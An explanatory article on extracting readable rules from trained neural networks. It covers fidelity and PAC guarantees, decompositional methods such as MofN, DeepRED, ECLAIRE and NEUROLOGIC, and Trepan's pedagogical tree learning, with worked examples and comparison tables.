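# Explaining neural networks with rules: rule extraction, logical proof and sampling-based PAC guarantees

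## What is a rule-based explanation of a neural network, and how is it graded?

Rule extraction restates what a trained neural network does as rules that a person can read and check. A network learns a task by adjusting its internal numbers until its answers fit a set of examples. These numbers produce answers without reasons, which is a problem for anyone relying on a network's diagnosis or loan decision. *Understanding the data* (Duch) lists a medical diagnosis system that Saito and Nakano published in 1988 among the early papers on rule extraction. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on the subject, many of them from the 1990s. The field then declined, but it has revived in recent years along with the wider interest in making networks interpretable. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers.

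Neural networks can also be explained without rules. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer, but the viewer has to work out how the network used them. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) ranks logical rules highest because they are explicit and don't leave this interpretation to the viewer.

### A neuron small enough to check by hand

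Most of this research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input made up of features, such as a patient's temperature or the brightness of a pixel, and returns one class from a finite list. A neural network does this with layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming value by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. In the simplest case, the function is a threshold, so the neuron fires (outputs 1) if the sum reaches a certain value and outputs 0 otherwise.

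A single neuron can be equivalent to a logical formula. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) gives the example of a neuron with two inputs, x1 and x2, that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when x1 + x2 − 0.5 is positive. This happens whenever at least one input is 1, so the neuron computes the formula "x1 or x2".

Now take a neuron with four yes/no inputs, x1 to x4 (1 for yes, 0 for no), and weights 4, 2, 2 and 1. It fires when the sum is at least 5. There are 16 possible inputs:

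| x2, x3, x4 | Sum when x1 = 0 | Sum when x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 5, fires |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 6, fires |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 7, fires |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 6, fires |
| 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 7, fires |
| 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 8, fires |
| 1, 1, 1 | 5, fires | 9, fires |

The neuron fires on eight of the 16 possible inputs. When x1 is on, turning on any one of the others brings the sum to at least 5. When x1 is off, all three others must be on. So the exact rule is "(x1 and at least one of x2, x3, x4) or (all three of x2, x3, x4)". The rule treats x2 and x4 alike even though x2 has twice the weight, because that difference never changes the neuron's output.

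### The forms an explanation can take

The simplest form of rule-based explanation is an if-then rule, such as "if x1 and x2, then the neuron fires." A list of such rules for one class is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an "or" of "and" clauses. The example neuron needs four clauses: (x1 and x2) or (x1 and x3) or (x1 and x4) or (x2 and x3 and x4).

The shorter wording, with "at least one of", uses what El Mekkaoui and colleagues call an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least m of its n conditions hold. Such a rule can be expanded into ordinary clauses, but the result can be long. For example, "at least 5 of these 10" becomes 252 clauses. They also list oblique rules, whose conditions are linear inequalities. By that definition, "4x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 + x4 ≥ 5" is itself an exact rule, though it only repeats the neuron's arithmetic.

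A decision tree is a branching series of tests, usually on one feature each, that ends in leaves labelled with a class. Every path from the root to a leaf is an if-then rule. A tree for the example neuron needs seven tests and eight leaves if it tests x1 first. For networks that process sequences, an automaton is often a better fit. An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that moves from one state to the next with each symbol. Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* describes how to extract automata that recognise a formal language, a set of symbol strings with an exact rule for membership.

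A sufficient feature set explains a network's answer on a single input. If the features in the set keep their values, the answer stays the same whatever values the other features take. Marques-Silva calls this an abductive explanation, and other papers call it a sufficient reason. Suppose all four inputs of the example neuron are 1. Then x1 and x2 form a sufficient set, since they contribute 6. The set of x2, x3 and x4 is also sufficient, contributing exactly 5, and it is minimal because removing any feature makes it insufficient. It is not minimum, because the set of x1 and x2 is smaller.

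A readable model does not necessarily give short explanations, and Marques-Silva disputes the common view that trees and rule lists are self-explanatory. In a small decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions, one input follows a path of five tests, but two of the features are enough to determine the class, because all eight combinations of the other three lead to the same result. Similarly, a tree for the example neuron that tests x1, x2, x3 and x4 in order makes four tests on the input 1, 0, 0, 1, though x1 and x4 suffice.

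### Fidelity, accuracy and scope

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a tree or rule set, built to imitate a network. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong. Its accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct answer. For example, the crude surrogate "the neuron fires when x1 is on" agrees with the neuron on 14 of the 16 inputs, a fidelity of 87.5%. It disagrees only on 1, 0, 0, 0 and on 0, 1, 1, 1.

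Now suppose that the true answer to the task is x1. The surrogate is then 100% accurate and the neuron only 87.5% accurate. The surrogate is the better classifier, but it is still wrong about the neuron in two cases, which are the neuron's two mistakes. An auditor looking for the network's errors would find none of them in this surrogate. This is a good reason to agree with *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (Ras, van Gerven and Haselager, 2018) that fidelity is arguably the most important property of an explanation. High fidelity does keep the two accuracies close, because on the same inputs they can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the neuron disagree.

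Researchers also grade rules on comprehensibility, which they usually measure by counting the rules and the conditions in each. This count is a rough proxy for whether anyone understands them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented Trepan, a method that builds a decision tree from a network's answers, and assessed the trees on comprehensibility as well as fidelity and accuracy. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list consistency, which is whether the extracted rules keep giving the same predictions when the network is retrained.

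All these grades depend on scope. A global explanation describes the network over all inputs, while a local one covers a single input or a region around it. Zhang and colleagues treat scope as a sliding scale, with explanations of a group of similar inputs in between. Ras and colleagues hold that local explanations are more faithful than global ones. That is plausible, since there is less to get right in a small region, but it also means that 99% fidelity is much easier to reach around one input than over all inputs.

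### Two meanings of "exact"

In one usage, an explanation is exact if it gives the same output as the network on every input. The four-clause DNF is exact in this sense. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts whole networks into rule lists with 100% fidelity, so the list has the same accuracy as the network and makes the same mistakes. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) converts a network exactly into a decision tree. The difficulty with exact explanations is their length, so *NN2Rules* also has a version that keeps only some of the rules, which is easier to read but no longer agrees with the network on every input.

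In the other usage, an explanation is exact if it is never wrong on the inputs it applies to, even if those are few. The rule "If x1 and x2, the neuron fires" has no exceptions, but it covers only four of the 16 inputs and misses four others on which the neuron also fires. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call the share of inputs that a rule covers its completeness, which here is 25%. As a full description of when the neuron fires, the rule has a fidelity of 75%, lower than that of the crude surrogate "x1". Sufficient feature sets are exact only in this sense.

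The two usages coincide if one collects enough rules. Together, all the minimal sufficient sets that make the example neuron fire form the four-clause DNF, which matches the neuron on every input. For a large network, such a collection can be far too long to write down.

### The probably approximately correct guarantee

Checking an explanation on sixteen inputs takes a minute, but a network with 100 yes/no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, too many to check one by one. A logic solver can sometimes prove from the network's weights that the explanation holds for all of them. The alternative is to test the explanation on a random sample and quantify the remaining uncertainty. The mathematics for this comes from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which introduced probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

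Write f for the network, h for the explanation and D for a probability distribution over inputs. The guarantee is:

Pr( error(h) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ, where error(h) = Pr( h(x) ≠ f(x) ) for x drawn from D

With probability at least 1 − δ over the random sample, the explanation disagrees with the network on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D. The error tolerance ε is the largest probability of disagreement that the guarantee allows. The failure probability δ is the maximum chance that an unrepresentative sample leads to an explanation that exceeds this tolerance. The distribution D determines which inputs count and how much.

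Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why the definition needs both an error tolerance, ε, and a failure probability, δ. A method that works from a sample has to tolerate some error, because ruling out every rare corner case may require seeing all possible inputs. Even approximate correctness is never certain, because any random sample can turn out to be unrepresentative. Both ε and δ can be made as small as one likes, but smaller values require more work.

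If all 16 inputs are equally likely, the crude surrogate "x1" has an error of 2/16, or 0.125, so it meets a tolerance of 0.15 but not one of 0.1. A test on ten random inputs has about a 26% chance of missing both inputs where the surrogate and the neuron disagree, which would give the surrogate a perfect score. The parameter δ has to allow for this kind of unlucky sample. The choice of D matters at least as much, even though it changes neither the neuron nor the surrogate. The surrogate's error is zero if D contains only inputs with exactly two yeses, and 25% if D contains only inputs with exactly one yes.

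Valiant's original definition differs from the modern one in some details. A single parameter sets both bounds, although Valiant remarks that two would be more precise. The learned formula may miss some positive cases but never gives a false positive. The learner can query inputs of its choice as well as receive random examples.

A trained network offers that last facility, since it will classify any input it is given. But a network can be harder to learn than the functions PAC theory normally considers. As Servedio describes it, the theory assumes that the unknown function belongs to a known class of simple functions, and nobody can guarantee that a network does. Valiant had already pointed out that if secure ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently, even approximately and with chosen queries. Networks can compute such functions, so no efficient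 method that sees only a network's answers would then succeed on every network. The PAC definition sets a standard for an explanation, and whether a short explanation meets it depends on the network. Neider and Ghosh (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, applied the standard to logical formulas in their method pacX.

### Sorting the methods: the 1995 taxonomy

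A method that uses the network's weights and activations is white-box, and one that uses only its outputs on chosen inputs is black-box. The older literature uses different terms, most of them from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Their taxonomy compares methods by the type of rule they produce, their "translucency" (how much they use the network's internals), their dependence on a special architecture or training procedure, the quality of the rules and the computation required. Of these criteria, later surveys have mostly kept translucency, which has three classes.

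Decompositional methods find rules for each hidden and output neuron, then combine them into rules that relate the network's inputs to its output. According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, these methods assume that each neuron's output takes only a few distinct values after training. The example neuron satisfies this by design. In other networks, researchers often have to impose this by quantisation, which *ERIC* (2020) describes as mapping real-valued states to binary or categorical ones, for example with a threshold.

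Pedagogical methods, such as Trepan, treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs. They work on any classifier because they don't use its weights. Ras and colleagues trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Craven and Shavlik, who proposed "viewing rule extraction as a learning task" with the network as the function to be learned. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle named these methods "pedagogical".

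Eclectic methods combine the two approaches, but definitions of them differ. Under the 1995 definition, which Ras and colleagues quote, an eclectic method uses knowledge of the architecture or weights "to complement a symbolic learning algorithm". The 2023 definition by El Mekkaoui and colleagues requires only that a method examine the neurons and then produce rules that go directly from inputs to outputs. Proof-based methods are white-box, but they are eclectic only under the 2023 definition. A solver works with every weight and returns a statement about inputs and outputs alone, but it does not learn from examples, as the 1995 definition requires.

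Older papers may use "local" in a different sense. Duch, for example, calls a method local if it analyses one neuron at a time, even if the finished rules describe the whole network. Today those rules would be called a global explanation.

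## How can rules be read from a network's weights and activations?

The oldest decompositional methods extract rules from one neuron at a time. The rules can be exact for a single threshold neuron, but fidelity becomes hard to keep when the rules for many neurons have to be combined.

### Subset search

If every input to a neuron is 0 or 1, its weights are enough to work out its rules. Each minimal set of inputs whose weights together reach the threshold, whatever the other inputs are, gives one if-then rule. Saito and Nakano searched for such sets in 1988. Fu described another search method, the KT algorithm, in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991) and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Towell and Shavlik call these methods "subset" algorithms in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993).

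The search checks smaller sets of inputs first. The example neuron has weights 4, 2, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 5, so no single input is enough. Of the six pairs, the three that include x1 reach 6, 6 and 5, and the other three fall short. The search then adds only one triple, x2, x3 and x4, whose weights sum to exactly 5, because every other triple contains a pair that already suffices. The three pairs and this triple form the four clauses of the DNF.

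An input with a negative weight can only appear in a rule with a "not". Suppose the neuron had a fifth input, x5, with weight −2. x1 and x2 would still contribute 6, but x5 could lower the sum to 4, so the rule would become "x1 and x2 and not x5". With x1, x2 and x3 all on, the sum is 8 and x5 can't bring it below 5, so that rule needs no "not". Towell and Shavlik's version of the algorithm first searches for sets of positive weights, then searches for negative weights that could bring each set's sum back below the threshold.

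The number of sets makes the search difficult. A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets of inputs, which is 16 for four inputs, about a million for 20, and about 4 × 10⁶⁸ for 228, the number of input units in one of Towell and Shavlik's networks. A better search order helps only to a point, because the search may have to return a very large number of rules. A neuron with 20 equal weights that fires when at least ten inputs are on has 184,756 minimal sets, each of which is a separate rule.

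Practical versions therefore limit the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but, according to Towell and Shavlik, still got more than 400 rules for just one of their network's 23 outputs. A cap also reduces fidelity. With at most two conditions per rule, the search on the example neuron would miss the rule for x2, x3 and x4, and fidelity would drop to 15 out of 16. In one of Towell and Shavlik's own problems, the lowest safe cap could have required considering more than 100,000 sets, so they limited the number of rules instead.

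In a network with hidden neurons, the search runs once for each hidden and output neuron, and the hidden neurons appear as conditions in the rules for the neurons they feed. This only works if hidden neurons also output values close to 0 or 1. Towell and Shavlik argue this is a mild assumption, since a small change to the usual activation function makes it behave almost like a step function.

### M-of-N rules

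Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules from a subset search often repeat a single pattern. In their own small example, three inputs B, C and D have equal weights and a fourth, E, has the same weight with a minus sign. Subset search returns four rules, which all amount to "at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E". Their method, MofN, looks for such groups directly:

1. Group the weights entering each neuron by similarity, merging the two closest groups until no two are closer than 0.25.
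2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Drop the groups that don't matter, either because they can never change whether the neuron fires or because no training example depends on them.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have changed when the neurons fire.
5. Write each neuron as one rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
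6. Simplify this into plain M-of-N rules, unless that would take more than five of them.

In the example neuron, the weights 2, 2 and 1 on x2, x3 and x4 average 5/3, and averaging keeps their total at 5. With x1 on, any one of these three inputs brings the sum to 5.67. The sum is 4 with x1 alone and 3.33 with two of the three but not x1. The averaged neuron fires on the same eight inputs as before. Simplifying gives two rules for when it fires, "x1 and at least 1 of x2, x3, x4" and "all 3 of x2, x3, x4".

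The published distance of 0.25 would not merge a weight of 1 with weights of 2, so this result requires a looser setting. But if the setting were so loose that all four weights fell into one group, their average would be 2.25 and the rule would become "at least 3 of the 4". That rule disagrees with the neuron on three inputs, so its fidelity is 81%. Retraining the threshold wouldn't help, because "at least 2 of the 4" is wrong on three other inputs.

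Towell and Shavlik illustrate the step that drops groups with a neuron that has seven incoming links, three with an average weight of 6.1 and four with an average of 1.1. Two strong links contribute 12.2, while one strong link and all four weak ones contribute 10.5. The threshold lies between these two sums, so the weak links never change the outcome and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 strong links". Towell and Shavlik estimate that the running time of the whole method grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per neuron, while that of subset search grows exponentially.

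They tested both methods on networks built from existing biological rules and then trained on examples. The hidden neurons therefore had names from the start, which made the extracted rules easier to read. One task, with 106 examples, was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, in sequences of 57 DNA letters. The other, with 1,000 examples, was to find splice junctions, the borders between the DNA that a cell keeps and the DNA it cuts out when making a protein.

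On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. Subset search produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, which agreed with the network 87% and 86% of the time. In a further run on all the promoter examples, MofN described a network of 3,000 links in nine rules, though Towell and Shavlik call them "somewhat murky". The rules left out the part of the original biological theory about the twist of the DNA helix, because the network had learned not to use it.

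Despite these overall figures, the rules leave out part of what the network does, which would matter to an auditor. When the network misclassified a training example, the M-of-N rules gave the same wrong answer only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. Such mistakes were rare, so these percentages are based on few cases. But the rules were also more accurate than the network on new splice-junction examples. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to reduced overfitting, since dropping small weights removes accidental patterns that the network picked up in training.

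Towell and Shavlik also ran tests on artificial problems whose correct rules they knew. In one, the network must decide whether exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary rules of six conditions each, or one rule with two M-of-N parts ("two of these six, and not three"). They started the networks from deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules. Whenever MofN learned this problem, it recovered the correct rules. With seven of the 15 damaged versions, the network could not learn even its training data, and extraction then rarely helped.

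All of this evidence comes from networks that started out as rules. The method requires such networks, and Towell and Shavlik list this as its first limitation. The DNA tasks also suit the method unusually well, because a promoter works if enough of several possible chemical bonds form, which is an M-of-N condition.

### Trees for each layer: DeepRED

The hidden neurons in an ordinary deep network are unlabelled, and their outputs can take any value in a range. CRED, a 2001 method by Sato and Tsukimoto for networks with one hidden layer, uses decision trees to turn these outputs into rules. It runs the training examples through the network, records the activation (output value) of each hidden neuron, and fits a tree that predicts the network's class from these activations. One path in the tree might be "if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, then class 1". For each such condition, CRED then fits another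 tree that predicts from the network's inputs whether the condition holds. It replaces the conditions with the rules from these trees, which gives rules that predict the class from the inputs.

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended this to any number of hidden layers. It first fits a decision tree that predicts the class from the last hidden layer. For each condition in that tree, it fits another tree that predicts the condition from the previous layer, and it repeats this back to the inputs. It then merges the trees' rules layer by layer until only conditions on the inputs remain.

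Merging multiplies the number of rules. Suppose a rule has the conditions h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, which take three and four rules to describe. Each merged rule combines one rule from each list, so the original rule becomes 12. If a rule has three conditions, and each takes four rules of two conditions to describe, one substitution turns it into 64 rules of six conditions. At the same rate, the next substitution turns each of those into 4⁶ rules, or 262,144 in total. DeepRED deletes contradictory rules and redundant conditions after each merge, which saves a great deal of memory, but growth is still exponential in the worst case.

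Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED on five small networks with a range of settings, and 65 of the 141 runs (46%) exceeded the limits of 10,000 MB of memory or 24 hours. The network with the most inputs took 784 pixels and decided whether a handwritten digit was a 1. Only four of its 21 runs finished, and none would have without a separate step that first removed unnecessary inputs.

DeepRED's best result came from a network that Zilke and colleagues built by hand to compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of eight yes/no inputs, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, DeepRED produced rules with perfect fidelity. A tree learner that had only the network's outputs for the same combinations never did better than chance. DeepRED succeeded because the hidden layers combine the inputs in pairs, so it needs every combination of a pair to appear in the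 sample, but not every combination of all eight. A trained network is unlikely to have such tidy hidden layers. The exact answer also explains little, since it takes 128 rules with eight conditions each.

DeepRED's results on trained networks were mixed. One artificial task had a true rule that compares real-valued features with each other, which a tree can hardly express. On this task, DeepRED's best rules beat the black-box tree and were much shorter. The black-box tree was clearly better on a similar task that a tree can express easily. More training data did not reliably improve DeepRED's fidelity, and Zilke and colleagues had no explanation for this.

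### Replacing whole clauses: ECLAIRE

DeepRED's rules multiply because it replaces conditions one by one. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this by replacing whole clauses. Its method, ECLAIRE, fits a separate tree for each hidden layer that predicts the network's answer directly from that layer's activations. Each path through the tree gives a rule with a clause such as "h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6". ECLAIRE then labels every training example by whether it satisfies the whole clause, and fits a second tree that predicts this label from the inputs. Each path to "yes" in the second tree becomes a final rule. If one clause needs three such rules and another needs four, the total is seven.

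The rules from all the layers form one set and vote on each input. With C5.0, a standard tree learner, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N is the number of training examples and m is the maximum number of neurons in a layer. This is polynomial, whereas DeepRED's running time is exponential.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks, using a 2016 laptop and averaging over five splits of the data. Their DeepRED is a reimplementation with C5.0, which works better than the original. They also included a black-box baseline, which fits C5.0 to the inputs and the network's answers. Each cell gives fidelity, number of rules and running time:

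| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Black-box tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two features out of ten | 88.1%; 9,150; 391 s | 91.4%; 87; 4 s | 53.0%; 1; 0.2 s |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 92.3%; 4,141; 329 s | 94.7%; 48; 61 s | 93.0%; 22; 21 s |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3%; 599; 523 s | 89.4%; 30; 54 s | 89.3%; 13; 17 s |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 81.0%; 5,143; 708 s | 87.4%; 396; 58 s | 85.4%; 58; 3 s |
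| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 86.4%; 263; 3,983 s | 94.6%; 1,485; 2,931 s | 94.1%; 151; 87 s |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 4.1%; 16,203; 2,849 s | 55.7%; 1,219; 473 s | 60.3%; 468; 5 s |

ECLAIRE is a better white-box method than DeepRED. Its fidelity is higher on five tasks and level on the sixth, and it usually uses far fewer rules. The exception is MiniBooNE, where DeepRED's rule set is small only because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had to prune its trees severely so that it would finish within six hours.

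The black-box tree comes within two percentage points of ECLAIRE's fidelity on four of the six tasks, with fewer than half as many rules, and it does better on letter recognition. A variant of ECLAIRE that also uses the raw inputs as a layer reaches 64.7% on letter recognition, with 1,842 rules. Reading the hidden layers made a large difference only on the XOR task, which is known to be hard for tree learners because neither relevant feature is informative on its own. ECLAIRE needed 87 rules for that task, although four rules with two conditions each would express the function, which the network had learned almost perfectly.

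The tumour-type figures are of little use for judging any of the methods, because 91.3% of the cases in that dataset belong to one class. A rule that always predicts this class would be right more often than any of the extracted rule sets.

Some work that sounds white-box never uses the network's weights. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) fit a tree to a network's outputs and convert the tree into rules, although they describe this as extracting logic from the weights. They get 14 rules for a breast cancer classifier and 31 for a diabetes classifier. The conversion to rules is exact, but as they point out, the tree only approximates the network.

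### Where substitution loses fidelity

A tree that stands in for part of a network is a surrogate fitted to a finite set of examples, and substituting one tree's rules into another's can compound their errors. Suppose the top rules match the network on 98% of inputs and depend on three conditions, and the rules for each condition are right on 98% of inputs. The combined rules can then be wrong on up to 8% of inputs, and another layer adds errors for every new condition. Some errors cancel out in practice, but nothing ensures that they will. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, gives this compounding as one reason few researchers have tried layer-by-layer extraction on deep networks.

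ECLAIRE gets from the inputs to the answer through only two trees, however deep the network is. This limits how much errors compound, but the second tree can be hard to learn. With 26 classes, few training examples satisfy any particular clause, so the tree must be learned from a handful of positive examples and thousands of negative ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues think this is why ECLAIRE did poorly at classifying letters.

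Stacking trees also makes the results unstable, because a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. On the XOR task, REM-D, an optimised version of DeepRED, averaged 3,337 rules with a standard deviation of 6,281 across the five splits, compared with a standard deviation of 16 for ECLAIRE. An auditor who ran REM-D twice could get very different rule sets for much the same network.

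A layer may also have no rules that are both short and accurate. Odense searched for the best M-of-N rules for each layer of various deep networks, with a setting that trades accuracy against complexity. In general, only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class probabilities, had rules that were both simple and accurate. Better merging can't produce such rules for the other layers. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) instead retrain the network to make rules easier to extract. The rules then describe the retrained network, which may not behave exactly like the original.

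None of the fidelity figures for these methods comes with a proof or a confidence bound. Towell and Shavlik measured agreement on the training examples. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used held-out examples, which is a fairer test, but their standard deviations describe variation between splits and do not bound the error over all inputs. Their theorem about ECLAIRE concerns its running time. Subset search on a single threshold neuron guarantees that its rules are correct, but this guarantee is lost when a fitted tree replaces the neuron's arithmetic.

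### Stopping at a hidden layer: NEUROLOGIC

If only the last layers have simple rules, one can write the rules in terms of hidden neurons and work out separately what those neurons respond to, as *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) does. In a chosen layer, the method looks for neurons that are more active on one class than on the others. It tries different thresholds for each neuron and scores each threshold by its "purity", the share of the class's examples at or above the threshold plus the share of all other examples below it. A perfect separation scores 2. If 90% of the "sadness" examples are at or above the threshold and 80% of the others are below it, the score is 1.7.

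NEUROLOGIC turns the best-scoring neurons for a class into yes/no conditions, or predicates, such as "neuron 12 is above its threshold". Each training example of the class has a pattern of yeses and noes, and each distinct pattern becomes a clause in a DNF. This DNF can be long and includes predicates that hardly matter, so NEUROLOGIC fits a decision tree to shorten it. The last step, which Geng and colleagues call grounding, connects each predicate to the input. For tables of numbers, another decision tree can do this.

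Geng and colleagues tested the method on four of the tasks from the ECLAIRE comparison. They also included CGXplain, a 2023 method by Hemker, Shams and Jamnik.

| Task | ECLAIRE | CGXplain | NEUROLOGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 91.4%; 87 clauses; 6 s | 92.4%; 3.6; 9 s | 90.3%; 10.8; 1 s |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 94.7%; 48; 124 s | 94.7%; 5.9; 463 s | 92.7%; 5.8; 6 s |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.4%; 30; 175 s | 89.1%; 5.2; 285 s | 92.0%; 3.6; 2 s |
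| MAGIC | 87.4%; 392; 240 s | 91.5%; 7.4; 45 s | 90.8%; 6.0; 17 s |

NEUROLOGIC is the fastest of the three methods, but it has the highest fidelity on only one task, the imbalanced tumour-type data, and CGXplain had already reduced the rule sets to a readable size. NEUROLOGIC's main advantage is therefore that it is fast enough to run on much larger networks.

Geng and colleagues ran the method on a version of DistilBERT that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. DistilBERT is a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with six layers and about 66 million parameters. Rules from its first layer classified 39% of the tweets correctly. Accuracy rose with each layer and reached 80.58% at the sixth, compared with 80.59% for the network itself. The sixth-layer rules for the four emotions contain 114 clauses in total, with about five conditions per clause.

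Geng and colleagues don't report fidelity for this experiment, and the near-identical accuracies don't determine it. The rules and the network each misclassify about 19.4% of the tweets. Fidelity could be almost 100% if they misclassify the same tweets, or as low as about 61% if they have no errors in common.

The 114 clauses are also about neurons, so a reader can't yet make sense of them. To connect them to words, Geng and colleagues hid a word in a tweet and checked whether a true clause became false. They did this for the top "sadness" rule in each layer. In the early layers the rule depended mostly on words such as "the", "i" and "of" in particular positions, and in the sixth layer on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression".

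The readable, word-level version scored an F1 of 0.499 at detecting sad tweets, while a plain dictionary of emotion words scored 0.297. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. The word-level version is clearly better than the dictionary, but it still makes many mistakes, and without a fidelity figure we can't tell how many of them the network also makes.

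## How can rules be learned from a network's answers alone?

Pedagogical methods learn rules or a tree from the network's answers, without examining its hidden layers. The answers serve as labels and take little computation to produce. A hospital with 303 patient records can't easily get more diagnoses, but its network can classify any number of invented patients.

### From searching for rules to learning them

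Many early methods searched through candidate rules and tested each one against the network. For a single neuron with n yes/no features, the sign of each weight shows whether a feature can only raise or only lower the output, so subset search has at most 2ⁿ sets to check. With hidden layers, the same feature can raise the output on some inputs and lower it on others, so a rule may require the feature to be on, require it to be off or leave it out. That makes 3ⁿ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 features.

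*Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1994) replaced the search with learning. Its algorithms learn "and" rules and M-of-N rules from the training examples and from queries to the network, and in the experiments this was more efficient than the search-based methods. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) describes the queries as subset queries, which test whether the network gives the same class to every input in a region. A "yes" proves that a rule has no exceptions. Subset queries are easy to answer for a single layer but hard for several, and the techniques available at the time could sometimes confirm only rules with more conditions than necessary.

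Trepan, their next method, instead uses membership queries, each of which returns the network's answer on one input. These queries take little computation, but even a thousand "yes" answers don't prove that the network will answer "yes" on the next input.

### How Trepan grows a tree

Trepan starts with a single leaf and replaces leaves with tests one at a time. For most tree learners the order makes little difference, because they keep going until they have separated the classes in their data. Trepan expects to stop early, since a tree that matches the whole network may be too large to read. It therefore always expands the leaf with the highest value of

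reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and is right on 95% of them scores 0.02. One that receives only 10% but is right on 70% scores 0.03, so Trepan expands it first.

An ordinary tree learner has less data to work with as the tree gets deeper. If it starts with 273 patients, four successive even splits leave about 17 in each branch, and it must use only those 17 to choose the next test. Trepan adds artificial inputs to each node before choosing a test. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 inputs per node, and Craven raised this to 10,000 in his thesis.

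The invented inputs must satisfy all the tests on the path to the node. Trepan picks each feature's value at random, according to how often each value occurs in the training data. If the path includes an M-of-N test, Trepan makes randomly chosen conditions true until enough of them hold. It never uses the same feature in two M-of-N tests on one path, because finding an input that satisfies overlapping tests can be a hard logic problem.

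To choose a test, Trepan first finds the single-feature test that most reduces the uncertainty about the network's answer. It then tries adding conditions, either keeping the number that must hold the same or raising it by one. For example, "at least 1 of a" can become "at least 1 of a, b" or "at least 2 of a, b". Trepan keeps a change only if the new test reduces the uncertainty further.

When all 16 inputs are equally likely, the uncertainty about the example neuron's output starts at one bit, because the neuron fires on exactly half of them. Knowing x1 removes 0.46 bits, while knowing any other single feature removes only 0.05. A greedy learner therefore splits on x1, which agrees with the neuron on 14 of the 16 inputs. Extending the test to "x1 or x2" or to "x1 and x2" would lower the gain to 0.31, so the learner keeps x1 alone. The search then builds the test "at least 1 of x2, x3, x4"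 in the branch where x1 is on, and "all 3 of x2, x3, x4" in the other branch. The finished tree matches the neuron on every input with three tests, while a tree of single-feature tests needs seven.

### When a node becomes a leaf

Trepan stops splitting a node when it is confident that almost all inputs reaching the node belong to one class. Let p be the true share of the node's most common class. Craven and Shavlik's test requires

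Pr( p < 1 − ε ) < δ

and they set both ε and δ to 0.05. Craven's thesis derives the number of inputs this takes from a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If every input seen so far has the same class, Trepan needs

m = z²(1 − ε)/ε

of them, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, z is about 1.645 and m comes to 52. If an input of another class turns up before then, the node goes back in the queue for splitting. The formula is an approximation. A node with exactly 5% of its inputs in other classes would produce 52 identical answers in a row about 7% of the time, and it would take 59 to push this below 5%.

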